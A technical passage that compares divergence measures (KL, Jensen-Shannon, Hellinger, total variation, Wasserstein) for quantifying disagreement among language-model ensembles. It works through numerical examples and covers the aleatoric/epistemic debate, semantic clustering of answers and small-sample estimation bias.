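The mean entropy is usually called aleatoric uncertainty, and the conflict term epistemic uncertainty. Kirchhof and colleagues show how little agreement there is about the term "epistemic". In their example, a learner estimating the probability that the answer to a question is yes has narrowed it down to exactly 0 or exactly 1, which corresponds to two fully certain models that give opposite answers.

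Epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum here if it means disagreement among the plausible models, but close to its minimum if it means the number of models that are still plausible, because the learner has ruled out every probability except two. Other researchers define it by how far a question lies from the training data, which gives no fixed value for this example. Kirchhof and colleagues list seven schools of thought about the two terms, but still consider the terms useful for conveying a rough idea if authors state which definition they mean.

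Wimmer and colleagues argue that the conflict term is a poor measure of ignorance and is closer to "a measure of divergence or conflict than of ignorance". They compare the two-possibility learner with one that gives equal weight to every probability from 0 to 1, a common way to represent complete ignorance. Both pools are 50–50, so both have a pooled entropy of 0.693 nats. But the conflict term is 0.693 for the first learner and only 0.193 for the second, even though the second seems to represent more ignorance.

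They also object to treating total uncertainty as the sum of the two parts. Before a learner has seen any data, its total and epistemic uncertainty should arguably both be at their maximum. If these maximums are equal, as they are for entropy and mutual information, the aleatoric part must be zero, even if the outcome is a coin toss.

Their experiments support the same conclusion, though less clearly. They trained ensembles of ten networks to classify small images, then reduced the resolution in steps, including one at 3 by 3 pixels. Accuracy fell sharply and the mean entropy rose, but the conflict term stayed low and almost constant. Some of the rise in entropy is appropriate, since a 3-by-3 image often lacks the information any classifier would need.

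Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, reply that an uncertainty measure follows from the choice of how to score predictions, so Wimmer and colleagues' axioms are constraints on that choice. If predictions are scored by log loss, which penalizes a prediction according to how surprising the outcome is under it, the conflict term is the appropriate measure of disagreement. Two certain, opposed models get the highest value because each is as far from the pool as possible. The second learner's beliefs are spread equally, so most of them are closer to the pool.

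Another axiom requires that epistemic uncertainty stay the same when a range of plausible probabilities shifts without changing its width. The conflict term violates this axiom, though only slightly in the example that both papers use. The term is 0.027 nats for probabilities spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.7, and 0.030 nats for those spread evenly between 0.45 and 0.85. Wimmer and colleagues give these values as 0.04 and 0.08 bits, but the second should be 0.043. As Alamri and colleagues explain, log loss gives more weight to differences between probabilities near 0 or 1. Under squared loss, the measure of disagreement becomes the variance of the models' probabilities, which does not change when the range shifts.

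Switching to variance does not settle the main argument. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) adopts a variance measure on the grounds that it avoids the axiom violations, including the failure to be highest under complete ignorance. But variance is 0.25 for the two-possibility learner and 0.083 for the learner with equally spread beliefs. If equally spread beliefs represent ignorance, variance ranks the two learners in the same order as the conflict term does.

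*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) acknowledges the conflict term's drawbacks but keeps it because it is widely used, has a clear conceptual basis and has worked well in practice. Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, want to replace the two-way split because researchers use two words for more than two quantities. They argue that the quantity behind BALD can help a system choose new data but only estimates how much uncertainty more data would eventually remove, and they warn that the error in this estimate can be large.

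*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that two common definitions of epistemic uncertainty contradict each other. One equates it with the mutual information, and the other with the uncertainty that more training data would remove. In the proof, a hidden coin toss determines the answers to one type of question, but all the training data come from a second type, whose answers do not depend on the coin. The uncertainty about the first type is 0.693 nats, all of it mutual information. No amount of data of the second type reduces it, but a single example of the first type would remove it.

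Young also shows that if training leads every member of an ensemble to the same prediction, their measured disagreement can fall to zero while this uncertainty remains. Similarly, if two language models learned the same wrong year from the same source, the conflict term would be zero even though both were wrong.

The two terms may also be hard to separate in practice. Kirchhof and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Mucsányi and co-workers that compared many estimation methods, including deep ensembles, and found rank correlations of 0.8 to 0.999 between estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. If the same held for groups of language models, reporting both terms would add little for most questions. But even with a high overall correlation, a few questions could have low mean entropy and high conflict, and single-model scores fail on these.

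For language models, the usual labels can mistake epistemic uncertainty for aleatoric uncertainty, and the reverse. Two models that hesitate between 1941 and 1942 lack a fact that is on record, so their uncertainty is epistemic, but it appears in the term labelled aleatoric. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which arises because a model that does not know an answer may invent a different one in each sample. The reverse happens if model A always answers the ambiguous question "When did the war begin?" with 1939 and model B always answers it with 1941. The conflict term, labelled epistemic, is then 0.693, even if both models have learned both dates.

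Sun and colleagues add that differences in style, such as length or formatting, can inflate the conflict term if the clustering does not remove them. It is therefore safer to treat a high conflict term as evidence that the answer depends on which model we ask, and to check separately whether the cause is missing knowledge, an ambiguous question or a clustering error.

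## How KL, Jensen-Shannon, Hellinger and Wasserstein score a confident disagreement

The conflict term uses KL divergence to compare each model with the pool, but other measures can replace it. Sun and colleagues also try Jensen-Shannon divergence, Hellinger distance and Wasserstein distance. The four measures give scores between 0.495 and 2.65 when applied directly to models A and B, which assign 95% probability to 1941 and 1942 respectively. To interpret a score, we need to know the measure's range, how it treats an answer that one model never gives, and which distributions it compares.

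### Definitions

Let p and q be two answer distributions over the same semantic clusters. The KL divergence KL(p‖q) is the average of ln [p(a) / q(a)] over answers drawn from p. It ranges from zero to infinity and depends on the order of the two distributions. Suppose a third model, C, splits evenly between 1941 and 1942. Then KL(A‖C) is 0.495, but KL(C‖A) is 0.830, because half of C's responses are 1942, which A rarely gives. An answer that p never gives adds nothing to KL(p‖q). If p sometimes gives an answer that q never gives, the divergence is infinite. This makes sense when KL is used to tell the two models apart, because a response with that answer cannot have come from q.

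The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares both distributions with their average, m = (p + q)/2:

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)

Jensen-Shannon divergence is the conflict term for two equally weighted models. Swapping the models doesn't change it, and an answer a that only p gives adds a finite ½ p(a) ln 2. The divergence never exceeds ln 2 (0.693 nats), even when the models have no answers in common, as Nielsen (2025) notes in *Two Types of Geometric Jensen–Shannon Divergences*.

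Nielsen adds that the square root of this divergence is a metric. The direct distance between two distributions is therefore never greater than the distance by way of a third. The divergence itself lacks this property. If A and B are certain of different answers and C splits evenly between them, JS is 0.693 between A and B but 0.216 between C and each of them, which adds up to only 0.432 by way of C. With square roots, the direct distance is 0.833 and the distance by way of C is 0.929. A metric is useful for sorting models into groups, because two models that are both close to a third cannot be far from each other.

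The Hellinger distance depends on how much the distributions overlap:

Hel(p, q) = √(1 − Σ √(p(a) q(a)))

The sum is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions with no answers in common, so the distance ranges from 0 to 1. An answer that only one model gives adds nothing to the sum.

The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(a) − q(a)|

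TV also ranges from 0 to 1 and equals the largest difference between the probabilities the two models give to the same set of answers. If TV is 0.1, for example, the models' probabilities for "1941 or earlier" differ by at most ten percentage points.

The Wasserstein distance additionally requires a distance d between answers. We can think of p as a pile of probability on each answer and ask how cheaply we can rearrange the piles to form q, if moving probability costs the amount moved times the distance. Formally, we pair each response X from p with a response Y from q and choose the pairing with the smallest average distance:

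W(p, q) = min E[d(X, Y)]

W lies between zero and the largest distance between any two answers. Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On Choosing and Bounding Probability Metrics*, prove that W is at least TV times the smallest distance between different answers and at most TV times the largest. If all different answers are one unit apart, both limits equal TV, and so does W.

| Measure | Range | Same in both directions? | Effect of an answer that only one model gives |
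|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 0 to ∞ | no | infinite in one direction, no contribution in the other |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0 to 0.693 | yes | adds ½ p(a) ln 2 |
| Hellinger | 0 to 1 | yes | adds nothing to the overlap |
| Total variation | 0 to 1 | yes | adds ½ p(a) |
| Wasserstein | 0 to the largest distance between answers | yes | adds the cost of moving its probability |

Papers define these measures differently, so the same disagreement can be reported as different numbers. Gibbs and Su omit the factor of 1/√2 from the Hellinger distance, so its maximum is √2, and they note that other texts use its square. The distance between A and B is 0.751 on the scale used here and 1.062 on theirs. Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measure Jensen-Shannon divergence in bits in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, so its maximum is 1. They report 0.558 bits (0.387 nats) between the emotion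 labels chosen by human annotators and those chosen by OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini.

### What happens as confidence rises

Suppose two models favour different answers with the same confidence, and each gives the rest of its probability to the other model's answer. The table shows each measure's score for this disagreement, with the answers one unit apart.

| Confidence of each model | KL | Jensen-Shannon | Hellinger | Wasserstein (= total variation) |
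|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.081 | 0.020 | 0.142 | 0.2 |
| 95% | 2.65 | 0.495 | 0.751 | 0.9 |
| 99.9% | 6.89 | 0.685 | 0.968 | 0.998 |
| 100% | ∞ | 0.693 | 1 | 1 |

At 95%, the calculations are:

- KL: 0.95 × ln(0.95/0.05) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.95) = 0.9 × ln 19 = 2.65
- Jensen-Shannon: the conflict term calculated earlier, 0.495
- Hellinger: an overlap of 2 × √(0.95 × 0.05) = 0.436, and √(1 − 0.436) = 0.751
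- Total variation: ½ × (0.9 + 0.9) = 0.9

KL keeps growing as the models become more confident because it depends on the ratio of two probabilities. At high confidence, each tenfold reduction in the probability that each model gives the other's answer adds about 2.3 nats. Jensen-Shannon, Hellinger and Wasserstein level off because almost all the probability is already on different answers. The extra growth in KL is of little use for detecting errors. A conflict between two models that are 99.9% confident is practically the same as one between two models that are 99.9999% confident, but KL is 6.9 nats in the first case and 13.8 in the second.

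The growth matters if we want to know which model produced a series of responses. KL(A‖B) is the average evidence that one response from A provides for A over B as its source. A value of 2.65 corresponds to odds of about 14 to 1. Gibbs and Su note that this evidence adds up across independent responses, while the Hellinger overlap multiplies, so it falls from 0.436 for one response to 0.190 for two.

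In practice, infinite KL estimates are common. Model B gives 1941 in 5% of its responses, but about 60% of ten-response samples from B will not include it. The estimate of KL(A‖B) is then infinite if 1941 appears in A's sample, although the true value is 2.65. Smoothing makes the estimate finite by giving every answer a small positive probability. But if each model repeats a single answer in all its samples, and the two answers differ, the score depends mainly on that probability. Replacing the zeros with 0.001 gives 6.9, and replacing them with 0.000001 gives 13.8.

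When two models each give 60% to opposite answers on a two-answer question, Jensen-Shannon is at 3% of its maximum, compared with 14% for Hellinger and 20% for total variation. When two distributions are similar, KL and Jensen-Shannon are roughly proportional to the square of the difference in probabilities. If both models lower their confidence from 60% to 55%, total variation halves from 0.2 to 0.1, but Jensen-Shannon falls from 0.020 to 0.005. Slight disagreements therefore add little to an average of Jensen-Shannon scores over many questions.

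### When the measures rank questions differently

All the scores in the table rise with confidence. If every question had two possible answers and the two models were equally confident in opposite ones, the measures would rank the questions identically and have the same AUROC. The rankings can differ when one model is more confident than the other or when there are more than two answers.

Suppose that on one question, A gives 1941 in 19 of 20 samples and 1942 in one, while B always gives 1941. On another question, the models favour different answers, and each gives its favoured answer in 60% of samples.

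| | One stray response | Different answers at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| KL(A‖B) | ∞ | 0.081 |
| Hellinger | 0.159 | 0.142 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.018 | 0.020 |
| Total variation | 0.05 | 0.2 |

KL and Hellinger score the stray response higher than the real disagreement, even though both models' most likely answer is the same there. Hellinger does so because square roots enlarge differences near zero. For example, √0.05 − √0 is 0.224, while √0.6 − √0.4 is only 0.142. Jensen-Shannon scores the two questions almost equally, and total variation scores the real disagreement four times as high as the stray response.

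Total variation can also miss how strongly a model favours one answer, which Gibbs and Su illustrate with distributions over ten answers. Suppose one model spreads its responses evenly over all ten, a second gives 20% to each of five answers, and a third gives 60% to one answer and 10% to each of four others. The total variation between the first model and either of the others is 0.5, even though only the third has a clear favourite. KL, calculated from the more concentrated model to the even one, is 0.693 for the second model and 1.075 for the third. Jensen-Shannon also rises, from 0.216 to 0.272.

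These differences matter less when both models are confident. Suppose each model gives at least 95% of its probability to one answer. If their top answers match, their distributions overlap by at least 95%, so TV is at most 0.05. If their top answers differ, A gives its top answer at least 95% and B gives that answer at most 5%, so TV is at least 0.9. TV therefore cannot fall between 0.05 and 0.9, however many answers there are.

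Jensen-Shannon has a similar gap, between 0.035 and 0.495. The upper end of the gap follows from a property that Nielsen calls information monotonicity, which means that merging answers never increases the divergence. If we merge every answer except A's favourite into one group, two confident models with different favourites still have a divergence of at least 0.495, so their divergence before merging must be at least that high.

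KL, Hellinger and total variation have the same property, so errors in semantic clustering change the scores in a predictable direction. Wrongly putting 1941 and 1942 in one cluster can only lower the scores, here to zero, and wrongly splitting two phrasings of the same answer can only raise them.

Two models can have a moderate divergence score even when they favour the same answer. If model A assigns 95% probability to 1941 and model B assigns it 55%, their Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.119, about six times the value for two models that favour different answers at 60% each. To find confident disagreement, a system should therefore also check each model's entropy and favoured answer.

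### Model against model, model against pool, and the average

Papers use "KL" for three different calculations. One compares two models directly, as in the table of confidence levels. Another compares one model with the pool, and the third averages the divergences from the pool over all the models. For A and B at 95% confidence, the direct comparison gives 2.65, while each model's divergence from the pool and the average are both 0.495. Five models have 20 direct comparisons, counting both directions, five comparisons with the pool, and one average.

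The average KL divergence to the pool is the generalized Jensen-Shannon divergence, so the result is the same whichever of the two a paper uses.

Sun and colleagues nevertheless test the two as alternatives. Their Jensen-Shannon version replaces the KL divergence from each model to the pool with the Jensen-Shannon divergence between that model and the pool. This is a new quantity because it compares both the model and the pool with their midpoint. If models A and B are certain of opposite answers, the pool is 50–50 and the midpoint for A has probabilities 0.75 and 0.25. The average divergence is then 0.216 instead of 0.693. Collaborative Entropy adds this average to the mean entropy, so switching from KL to Jensen-Shannon also reduces the influence of conflict on the total score.

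Sun and colleagues attribute KL's advantage to its asymmetry. They argue that we want to know whether a model is an outlier relative to the group, and that symmetric measures "underestimate" the divergence of a confident dissenter. Direction does matter, since KL from the pool to a model that is certain of its answer is infinite whenever any other model gives a different one. But a lower score isn't necessarily an underestimate, because the measures have different scales. And if the models are weighted equally, their average KL to the pool is also symmetric, since swapping two models doesn't change it.

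The pool is also a natural reference point. According to *On a Variational Definition for the Jensen-Shannon Symmetrization of Distances*, Sibson studied a definition of the Jensen-Shannon divergence in 1969 that does not mention the pool at all. It takes the smallest average KL divergence from the models to any common reference distribution r. The pool achieves this minimum, because

Σ wᵢ KL(pᵢ‖r) = Σ wᵢ KL(pᵢ‖p̄) + KL(p̄‖r)

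and the last term is zero only when r is the pool. If we had to describe all the models with one distribution, the pool would leave the least average surprise.

Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2023), in *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty*, object that the pool may not match any model that could be true. When A and B are certain of different answers, for instance, the pool is 50–50, which neither of them believes. They propose comparing the models directly and averaging the KL divergence over all pairs, including each model with itself. This average splits into two parts:

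Σ wᵢ wⱼ KL(pᵢ‖pⱼ) = Σ wᵢ KL(pᵢ‖p̄) + Σ wⱼ KL(p̄‖pⱼ)

To derive this, we write ln[pᵢ(a)/pⱼ(a)] as ln[pᵢ(a)/p̄(a)] + ln[p̄(a)/pⱼ(a)] and average each part. For A and B at 95% confidence, the four pairs have divergences of 0, 2.65, 2.65 and 0, which average 1.325. The conflict term contributes 0.495, and the divergence from the pool back to the models contributes 0.830. Neither part can be negative, so the pairwise average is never smaller than the conflict term.

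The pairwise average did slightly better in most of their tests on image classifiers, but those classifiers give every label a positive probability. Distributions estimated from sampled text often contain zeros, and the pairwise average becomes infinite if one model gives even a single answer that another does not. Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2024) confirm in *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* that, of the references they consider, only the pool guarantees a finite result.

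Their later paper sorts uncertainty measures by which model makes the prediction and what stands in for the unknown truth. The prediction can come from one fixed model, the pool, or a model drawn at random. The stand-in for the truth can be another single model, the pool, or each model in turn. If the pool fills both roles, the divergence is always zero because it compares the pool with itself. The average KL to the pool applies when a randomly chosen model makes the prediction.

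Researchers found that when a task depends on which model makes the prediction, it is best to match the measure to that model. If a user will receive only model A's answer, A's divergence from the pool is more relevant than the group's average divergence.

### Finding the dissenting model

Suppose four of five equally weighted models always answer 1941 and the fifth always answers 1942. The pool has probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. The dissenter's KL divergence from the pool is −ln 0.2 = 1.609, and that of each other model is −ln 0.8 = 0.223. The average is

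0.2 × 1.609 + 0.8 × 0.223 = 0.500

The average shows that the models disagree, and its individual terms identify the dissenter, which alone contributes 0.322 of the 0.500, or 64%.

Symmetric measures identify the same model:

| Measure, from model to pool | Dissenter | Each other model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 1.609 | 0.223 | 7.2 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.423 | 0.075 | 5.6 |
| Total variation | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4.0 |
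| Hellinger | 0.743 | 0.325 | 2.3 |

KL from each model to the pool separates the dissenter most clearly, which supports Sun and colleagues' preference for KL in this role. KL in the other direction cannot single out the dissenter. It is infinite for all five models, because each gives zero probability to at least one answer in the pool.

As a group grows, a lone dissenter's KL term rises, but the average term falls. For K equally weighted models, the dissenter's term is ln K, which is 1.099 for three models and 2.303 for ten, while the average falls from 0.637 to 0.325. A system that records only the average could miss a dissenter in a large group, so it should also record the largest individual term. With two models, both terms are 0.693, so the outlier cannot be identified from the scores.

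Weights can reverse the result, making the four models that agree look like the outliers. If the dissenter has a weight of 0.6 and the other four have 0.1 each, the pool favours the dissenter's answer, 1942. The dissenter's term falls to −ln 0.6 = 0.511, while each of the others has a term of −ln 0.4 = 0.916.

An outlier model can be right. If we swap 1941 and 1942 in every model's responses, all the numbers stay the same, but the outlier is now the only model with the right answer. A model that answers correctly will be an outlier whenever the others share an error.

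*Uncertainty-Aware Answer Selection for Improved Reasoning in Multi-LLM Systems* (Agrawal, Aralikatti et al., 2025) gives a rough indication of how often voting discards a right answer. The study took one answer from each of three small models on six MMLU subjects. Majority voting, with a random choice when there was no majority, was right on 54.5% of the questions on average. The best possible choice among the models' answers would have been right on 72.2%. The gap of almost 18 percentage points includes questions on which all three models disagreed and the random choice missed the correct answer, so two models must have outvoted a correct third on a smaller share of questions. That share is still large enough to make it risky to discard the outlier automatically.

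### When the distance between answers matters

KL, Jensen-Shannon, Hellinger and total variation use only the probabilities that the two models give to each answer. Renaming the answers in the same way for both models would not change any of these scores. They therefore cannot distinguish a near miss from a large error.

Suppose model A always answers 1941, and we compare it with one model that always answers 1942 and another that always answers 1917. With distance measured in years, the Wasserstein scores are 1 and 24. For both pairs, KL is infinite, Jensen-Shannon is 0.693, and Hellinger and total variation are 1. If the models in each pair are instead 95% confident and give each other's answer 5% of the time, 0.9 of the probability has to move, so the Wasserstein scores fall to 0.9 and 21.6.

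The larger distance can be informative. A model that answers 1917 may have understood the question differently, since the United States entered the First World War that year. Distance also matters for estimates such as a drug dose or a delivery date, where a small error often does less harm than a large one.

The choice of measure can also change which model looks like the outlier. Suppose three of five models always answer 1941, one always answers 1942 and one always answers 1917. The last two have the same KL divergence from the pool, 1.609, because each gives an answer that no other model gives. By Wasserstein distance, the model that answers 1942 is close to the majority, at 5.6 years from the pool compared with 5.0 for the models that answer 1941, while the model that answers 1917 is 19.4 years from the pool.

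Wasserstein distance is misleading if only the exact year counts as correct, and it can rank questions wrongly for the same reason. If A always answers 1941 and B answers 1941 in 90% of its samples and 1917 in 10%, their Wasserstein distance is 2.4 years. The distance between two models that are certain of 1941 and 1942 is only 1 year, even though they always disagree and A and B usually agree. Total variation is 0.1 for A and B and 1 for the two certain models, which better reflects how often each pair gives conflicting answers.

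The unit also affects the score. A distance of 24 years becomes 288 if we count in months. When Sun and colleagues use Wasserstein in their formula, they add it to an entropy, so the balance between the two terms depends on the unit. We can avoid this by dividing all distances by the largest error that matters for the question, but someone has to decide how large that is.

Free-text answers have no built-in distance between them. Yu and colleagues treat each semantic cluster as a separate class rather than as a point in a space. Numbering the clusters and using the difference between their numbers as the distance would be a mistake, because clusters 1 and 5 would then be four times as far apart as clusters 1 and 2 only because the software created them in that order. Emotion labels raise a similar problem in the study by Inoshita and colleagues, which reports the Wasserstein distance alongside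 Jensen-Shannon, because there is no obvious distance between amusement and annoyance.

The distances could come from an embedding, which represents a text as a list of numbers so that texts with related content tend to be close together. "The drug is safe during pregnancy" and "The drug is not safe during pregnancy" contradict each other, but they share a topic and almost all their words, so their embeddings can be very similar. If they are 0.1 apart, and two differently worded statements that the drug is safe are 0.2 apart, then two models that are certain of opposite answers would score lower than two models that agree but use different words.

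A safer approach is to decide first whether answers contradict each other and then assign distances. Contradictory answers could be one unit apart, and compatible answers that differ in detail could be closer. For example, one model might answer "1941" and another "December 1941" when asked when the United States entered World War II. Clustering that requires each answer to imply the other would separate them, because "1941" does not imply December, and total variation would be 1. If the distance between the two answers is set to 0.1, the Wasserstein score is 0.1, while a conflict between 1941 and 1942 still scores 1.

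### Which measure suits which purpose

| Purpose | Suitable measure | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring conflict in a whole group, separately from hesitation | Average KL to the pool, which is generalized Jensen-Shannon | It is finite and, with matching weights, adds to the mean entropy to give the pooled entropy. |
| Finding the model that stands apart | Each model's KL divergence to the pool | It is finite and separates a certain dissenter most clearly, but it does not show which model is wrong. |
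| Setting a threshold for conflict between two models | Total variation | It is a difference in probability, and confident agreement and confident conflict have widely separated scores. |
| Sorting models into groups with similar answers | Square root of Jensen-Shannon, Hellinger or total variation | All three are metrics. Hellinger is the most sensitive to rare answers. |
| Working out which of two models produced a series of responses | KL from one model to the other | It measures the average evidence per response, but it needs reliable estimates of small probabilities. |
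| Comparing dates, doses or other quantities | Wasserstein, in the units of the answer | It takes the size of the difference into account, so it suits questions on which near misses do less harm. |
| Comparing free-text answers without an agreed distance | Jensen-Shannon or total variation over semantic clusters | Neither requires a distance, so similar wording cannot hide a contradiction once the clusters are correct. |

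## Obtaining comparable answer distributions from different models

All these measures compare the probabilities that different models give to the same answers. Before we can compute any of them, we have to sort the models' responses into one shared set of answers. Yu and colleagues do this in four steps:

1. Ask each model the same question several times.
2. Put the responses from all the models together.
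3. Group the responses that mean the same, whichever model they came from.
4. For each model, calculate the share of its responses in each group.

Suppose models A and B each answer the question about the war ten times. The group for 1941 contains nine responses from A and two from B, and the group for 1942 contains one from A and eight from B. A's estimated probabilities are then 0.9 for 1941 and 0.1 for 1942, and B's are 0.2 and 0.8. If a model has no responses in a group, its estimated probability for that answer is zero.

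Step 3 has to group the responses from all the models together. If we grouped each model's responses separately, we would get shares of 0.9 and 0.1 for A and 0.8 and 0.2 for B. The models would look almost identical, because we wouldn't know that the larger group means 1941 for A and 1942 for B.

The wording of the question can also affect the result. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, found that a Qwen model's self-consistency differed by 0.16 on average between two phrasings of the same question. Part of that difference is chance, since they drew only 16 samples per phrasing, but it is safest to give every model the same prompt. Some methods vary the wording on purpose. For example, SAC3 samples across both paraphrases and models (*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, 2026). With such methods, every model should receive the same set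 of paraphrases.

### Deciding whether two responses mean the same

Researchers usually run the two-way entailment test with a natural language inference (NLI) model, a small language model trained to decide whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The test treats "1941" and "December 1941" as different answers, although both give the same year.

A large language model can judge the same pairs. Yu and colleagues instruct their judge to ignore differences in wording and formatting, but to separate a definite answer from a statement that the evidence is unclear. Two answers count as equivalent only if the judge accepts them in both orders. If both responses contain whole numbers, the software first checks that the numbers match. This keeps 1941 and 1942 apart, but it would also separate "1941" from "7 December 1941", because only the second contains a 7.

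*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed et al., 2025) compared both methods with a person's sorting of responses to 131 short questions. When the responses had several meanings, the NLI model agreed with the person on 85% of pairs and the language-model judge on 84%. When all the responses meant the same, the NLI model agreed on 89% and the judge on 80%. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, an old model, so current ones may do better.

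NLI models do much worse on computer code. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) found in *Functional Entropy* that these models put most programs written for the same task into a single group, even when the programs behaved differently. Using a language model as the judge largely solved the problem. When it classified two programs as equivalent, running them confirmed this in 93% to 97% of cases.

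For short factual answers, simple text matching can be enough. *Anchor and Check* (Chejarla, 2026) treated two answers as the same if they matched exactly apart from capitalization, punctuation and articles. Replacing this rule with a small NLI model lowered the AUROC of every agreement-based method by 1.1 to 2.6 percentage points. In an audit of 200 answer pairs that the NLI model had merged, 8% of the merges were clearly wrong.

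The groups can depend on the order of the responses, even if we accept every decision about a pair. Chejarla gives the example of a rule for dates that treats a missing month as matching any month. "1941" then matches both "June 1941" and "December 1941", which do not match each other. If the software compares each new response only with the first member of each group, starting with "1941" puts all three dates in one group, while starting with "June 1941" produces two groups. Shuffling the responses and regrouping them shows whether the order matters for a particular question.

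### Grouping too finely or too coarsely

Suppose we ask three equally weighted models for the year of an event. Model A always writes "1941", B always "December 1941" and C always "1942".

| Grouping | Groups | Conflict term | KL from A, B and C to the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | "1941" with "December 1941"; "1942" alone | 0.637 | 0.405, 0.405, 1.099 |
| Too fine | each response alone | 1.099 | 1.099, 1.099, 1.099 |
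| Too coarse | all three together | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Grouping answers too finely makes models A and B appear to disagree, and C no longer stands out as the only model with a different year. If the groups are too coarse, C's answer is counted as the same as the others, which hides its error.

Wrong splits are most harmful when the models write in different styles. If B always adds the month and A never does, the error affects every comparison between them, so drawing more samples does not help. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) reports that NLI grouping was 94% accurate on short answers. Most of the errors came from splitting wordy refusals that all expressed the same lack of knowledge.

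Similarity scores that skip the grouping step can also reflect style rather than content. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) piloted an embedding-based measure that rated Baidu's ernie-4.5 as the clearest outlier. Inspection showed that the distance came from its long, heavily formatted responses. When Parikh asked for one-word answers, ernie-4.5 was in the more conventional half of the models.

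Asking every model for a short answer in the same format removes much of this problem, but it can also change the answers. When Parikh asked 105 models to name a painter in one word, 59% of the answers were Picasso. Without the length limit, the most common answer was Vincent van Gogh.

We also have to decide how to treat refusals. Suppose A declines to answer in half of its responses and gives 1941 in the rest, while B always gives 1941. If refusals form their own group, the conflict term is 0.216, although the models' answers never contradict each other. If we drop refusals, as Matta and colleagues do, the conflict term is zero, but we lose the information that A refused half the time. Reporting the refusal rate separately lets us record both the refusals and the lack of conflict.

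### Why token probabilities are hard to compare

Comparing the probabilities that models compute for each token, instead of sampling answers, rarely works between models from different families because each family has its own vocabulary of tokens. One may store "1941" as a single token, while another splits it into "19" and "41". Their next-token probabilities then refer to different sets of possible continuations, and formulas such as KL need a shared set.

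Differences in wording cause a further problem, even when the vocabularies match. If A begins its response with "1941" and B with "The United States entered", their probabilities for the first token are almost completely different, although both responses give the same year.

Summing the probabilities of whole responses within each semantic cluster avoids part of this difficulty. But researchers often adjust these probabilities for length, as Sun and colleagues do, and the adjustment depends on how a model divides text into tokens. The adjusted value is typically the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which for a two-token answer is the square root of the total probability.

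Suppose two models both give 1941 a probability of 0.9 and 1942 a probability of 0.1. Length normalization takes the nth root of the probability of an n-token answer. If the first model writes each year as one token, its values don't change. If the second uses two tokens, its values become 0.949 and 0.316, or 0.75 and 0.25 after rescaling to add up to 1. The models now appear to differ even though their original distributions are identical. Counting how often each answer appears in sampled responses avoids this problem and doesn't require token probabilities, which some commercial providers withhold.

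Multiple-choice questions avoid most of these difficulties because every model chooses from the same list. *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (Till, Smeaton and colleagues, 2025) counts two responses as the same if they select the same option, whatever reasoning comes before it. For mathematics problems, it checks whether the final answers are mathematically equal, so neither type of question needs a judge to compare responses.

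When models choose from a fixed list of answers, they can favour a particular letter whatever it stands for, as Ding's experiment with shuffled options showed, so it is better to vary the order and translate each letter back into its answer. A fixed list can also hide a disagreement. If the only options are 1941 and 1942, a model that would have answered 1917 has to choose one of them.

### Errors from small samples

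An answer with a true probability of 10% is absent from ten independent samples 35% of the time, since 0.9¹⁰ is 0.349. Reducing that chance below 5% takes 29 samples.

An answer missing from one model's sample can make the estimated KL divergence between two models infinite, even if the models are identical. Suppose A and B both give 1941 with probability 0.9 and 1942 with probability 0.1, so the true divergence is zero. With ten answers sampled from each, there is a 23% chance that 1942 appears in A's sample but not in B's, which makes the estimate of KL(A‖B) infinite.

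With smoothing, the result again depends on the constant added to each count. Suppose model A answers 1941 nine times and 1942 once, and model B answers 1941 all ten times. Adding 1 to every count gives a KL divergence of 0.036 nats, while adding 0.01 gives 0.371, about ten times as much.

Jensen-Shannon divergence needs no smoothing, but its estimates are too high on average, as *Quantifying the Dissimilarity of Texts* (2023) derives for word frequencies. Samples from two identical models rarely have the same counts, and any chance difference raises the score above zero because the divergence cannot be negative.

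Entropy estimated from a small sample is too low on average, by about (J − 1)/(2n) nats for J possible answers and n samples. Suppose we draw ten samples from each of three identical models that choose among four answers. Each model's estimated entropy is then too low by about 3/20, or 0.15 nats. The pooled estimate uses all 30 samples, so it is too low by only about 3/60, or 0.05 nats. The conflict term is the pooled entropy minus the mean entropy of the models, so it is too high by about 0.10 nats, and some of the uncertainty within the models is counted as conflict between them.

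For K models with N samples each, the same calculation gives

bias ≈ (J − 1)(K − 1) / (2KN)

In *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information*, Bâ (2026) derives this formula for mutual information in general, where KN is the total number of observations. In Bâ's example, which relates three age groups of drivers to four levels of insurance claim, the true mutual information is 0.0097 nats. With 100 observations, the bias is about 0.03 nats, three times the true value.

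The formula assumes that the samples are independent, the set of possible answers is fixed, and every model gives every answer a nonzero probability. It also leaves out terms that shrink faster than 1/N, so it is reliable only when even the rarer answers appear several times. With ten samples per model, it can be far off. For three identical models and four equally likely answers, the exact bias is about 0.12. If one answer has a probability of 97% and the other three have 1% each, the bias is only about 0.03, so subtracting the formula's 0.1 would overcorrect.

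The correction is also wrong when both models are fully confident and disagree. If A always answers 1941 and B always answers 1942, every sample gives a conflict term of exactly 0.693, so there is no bias to remove.

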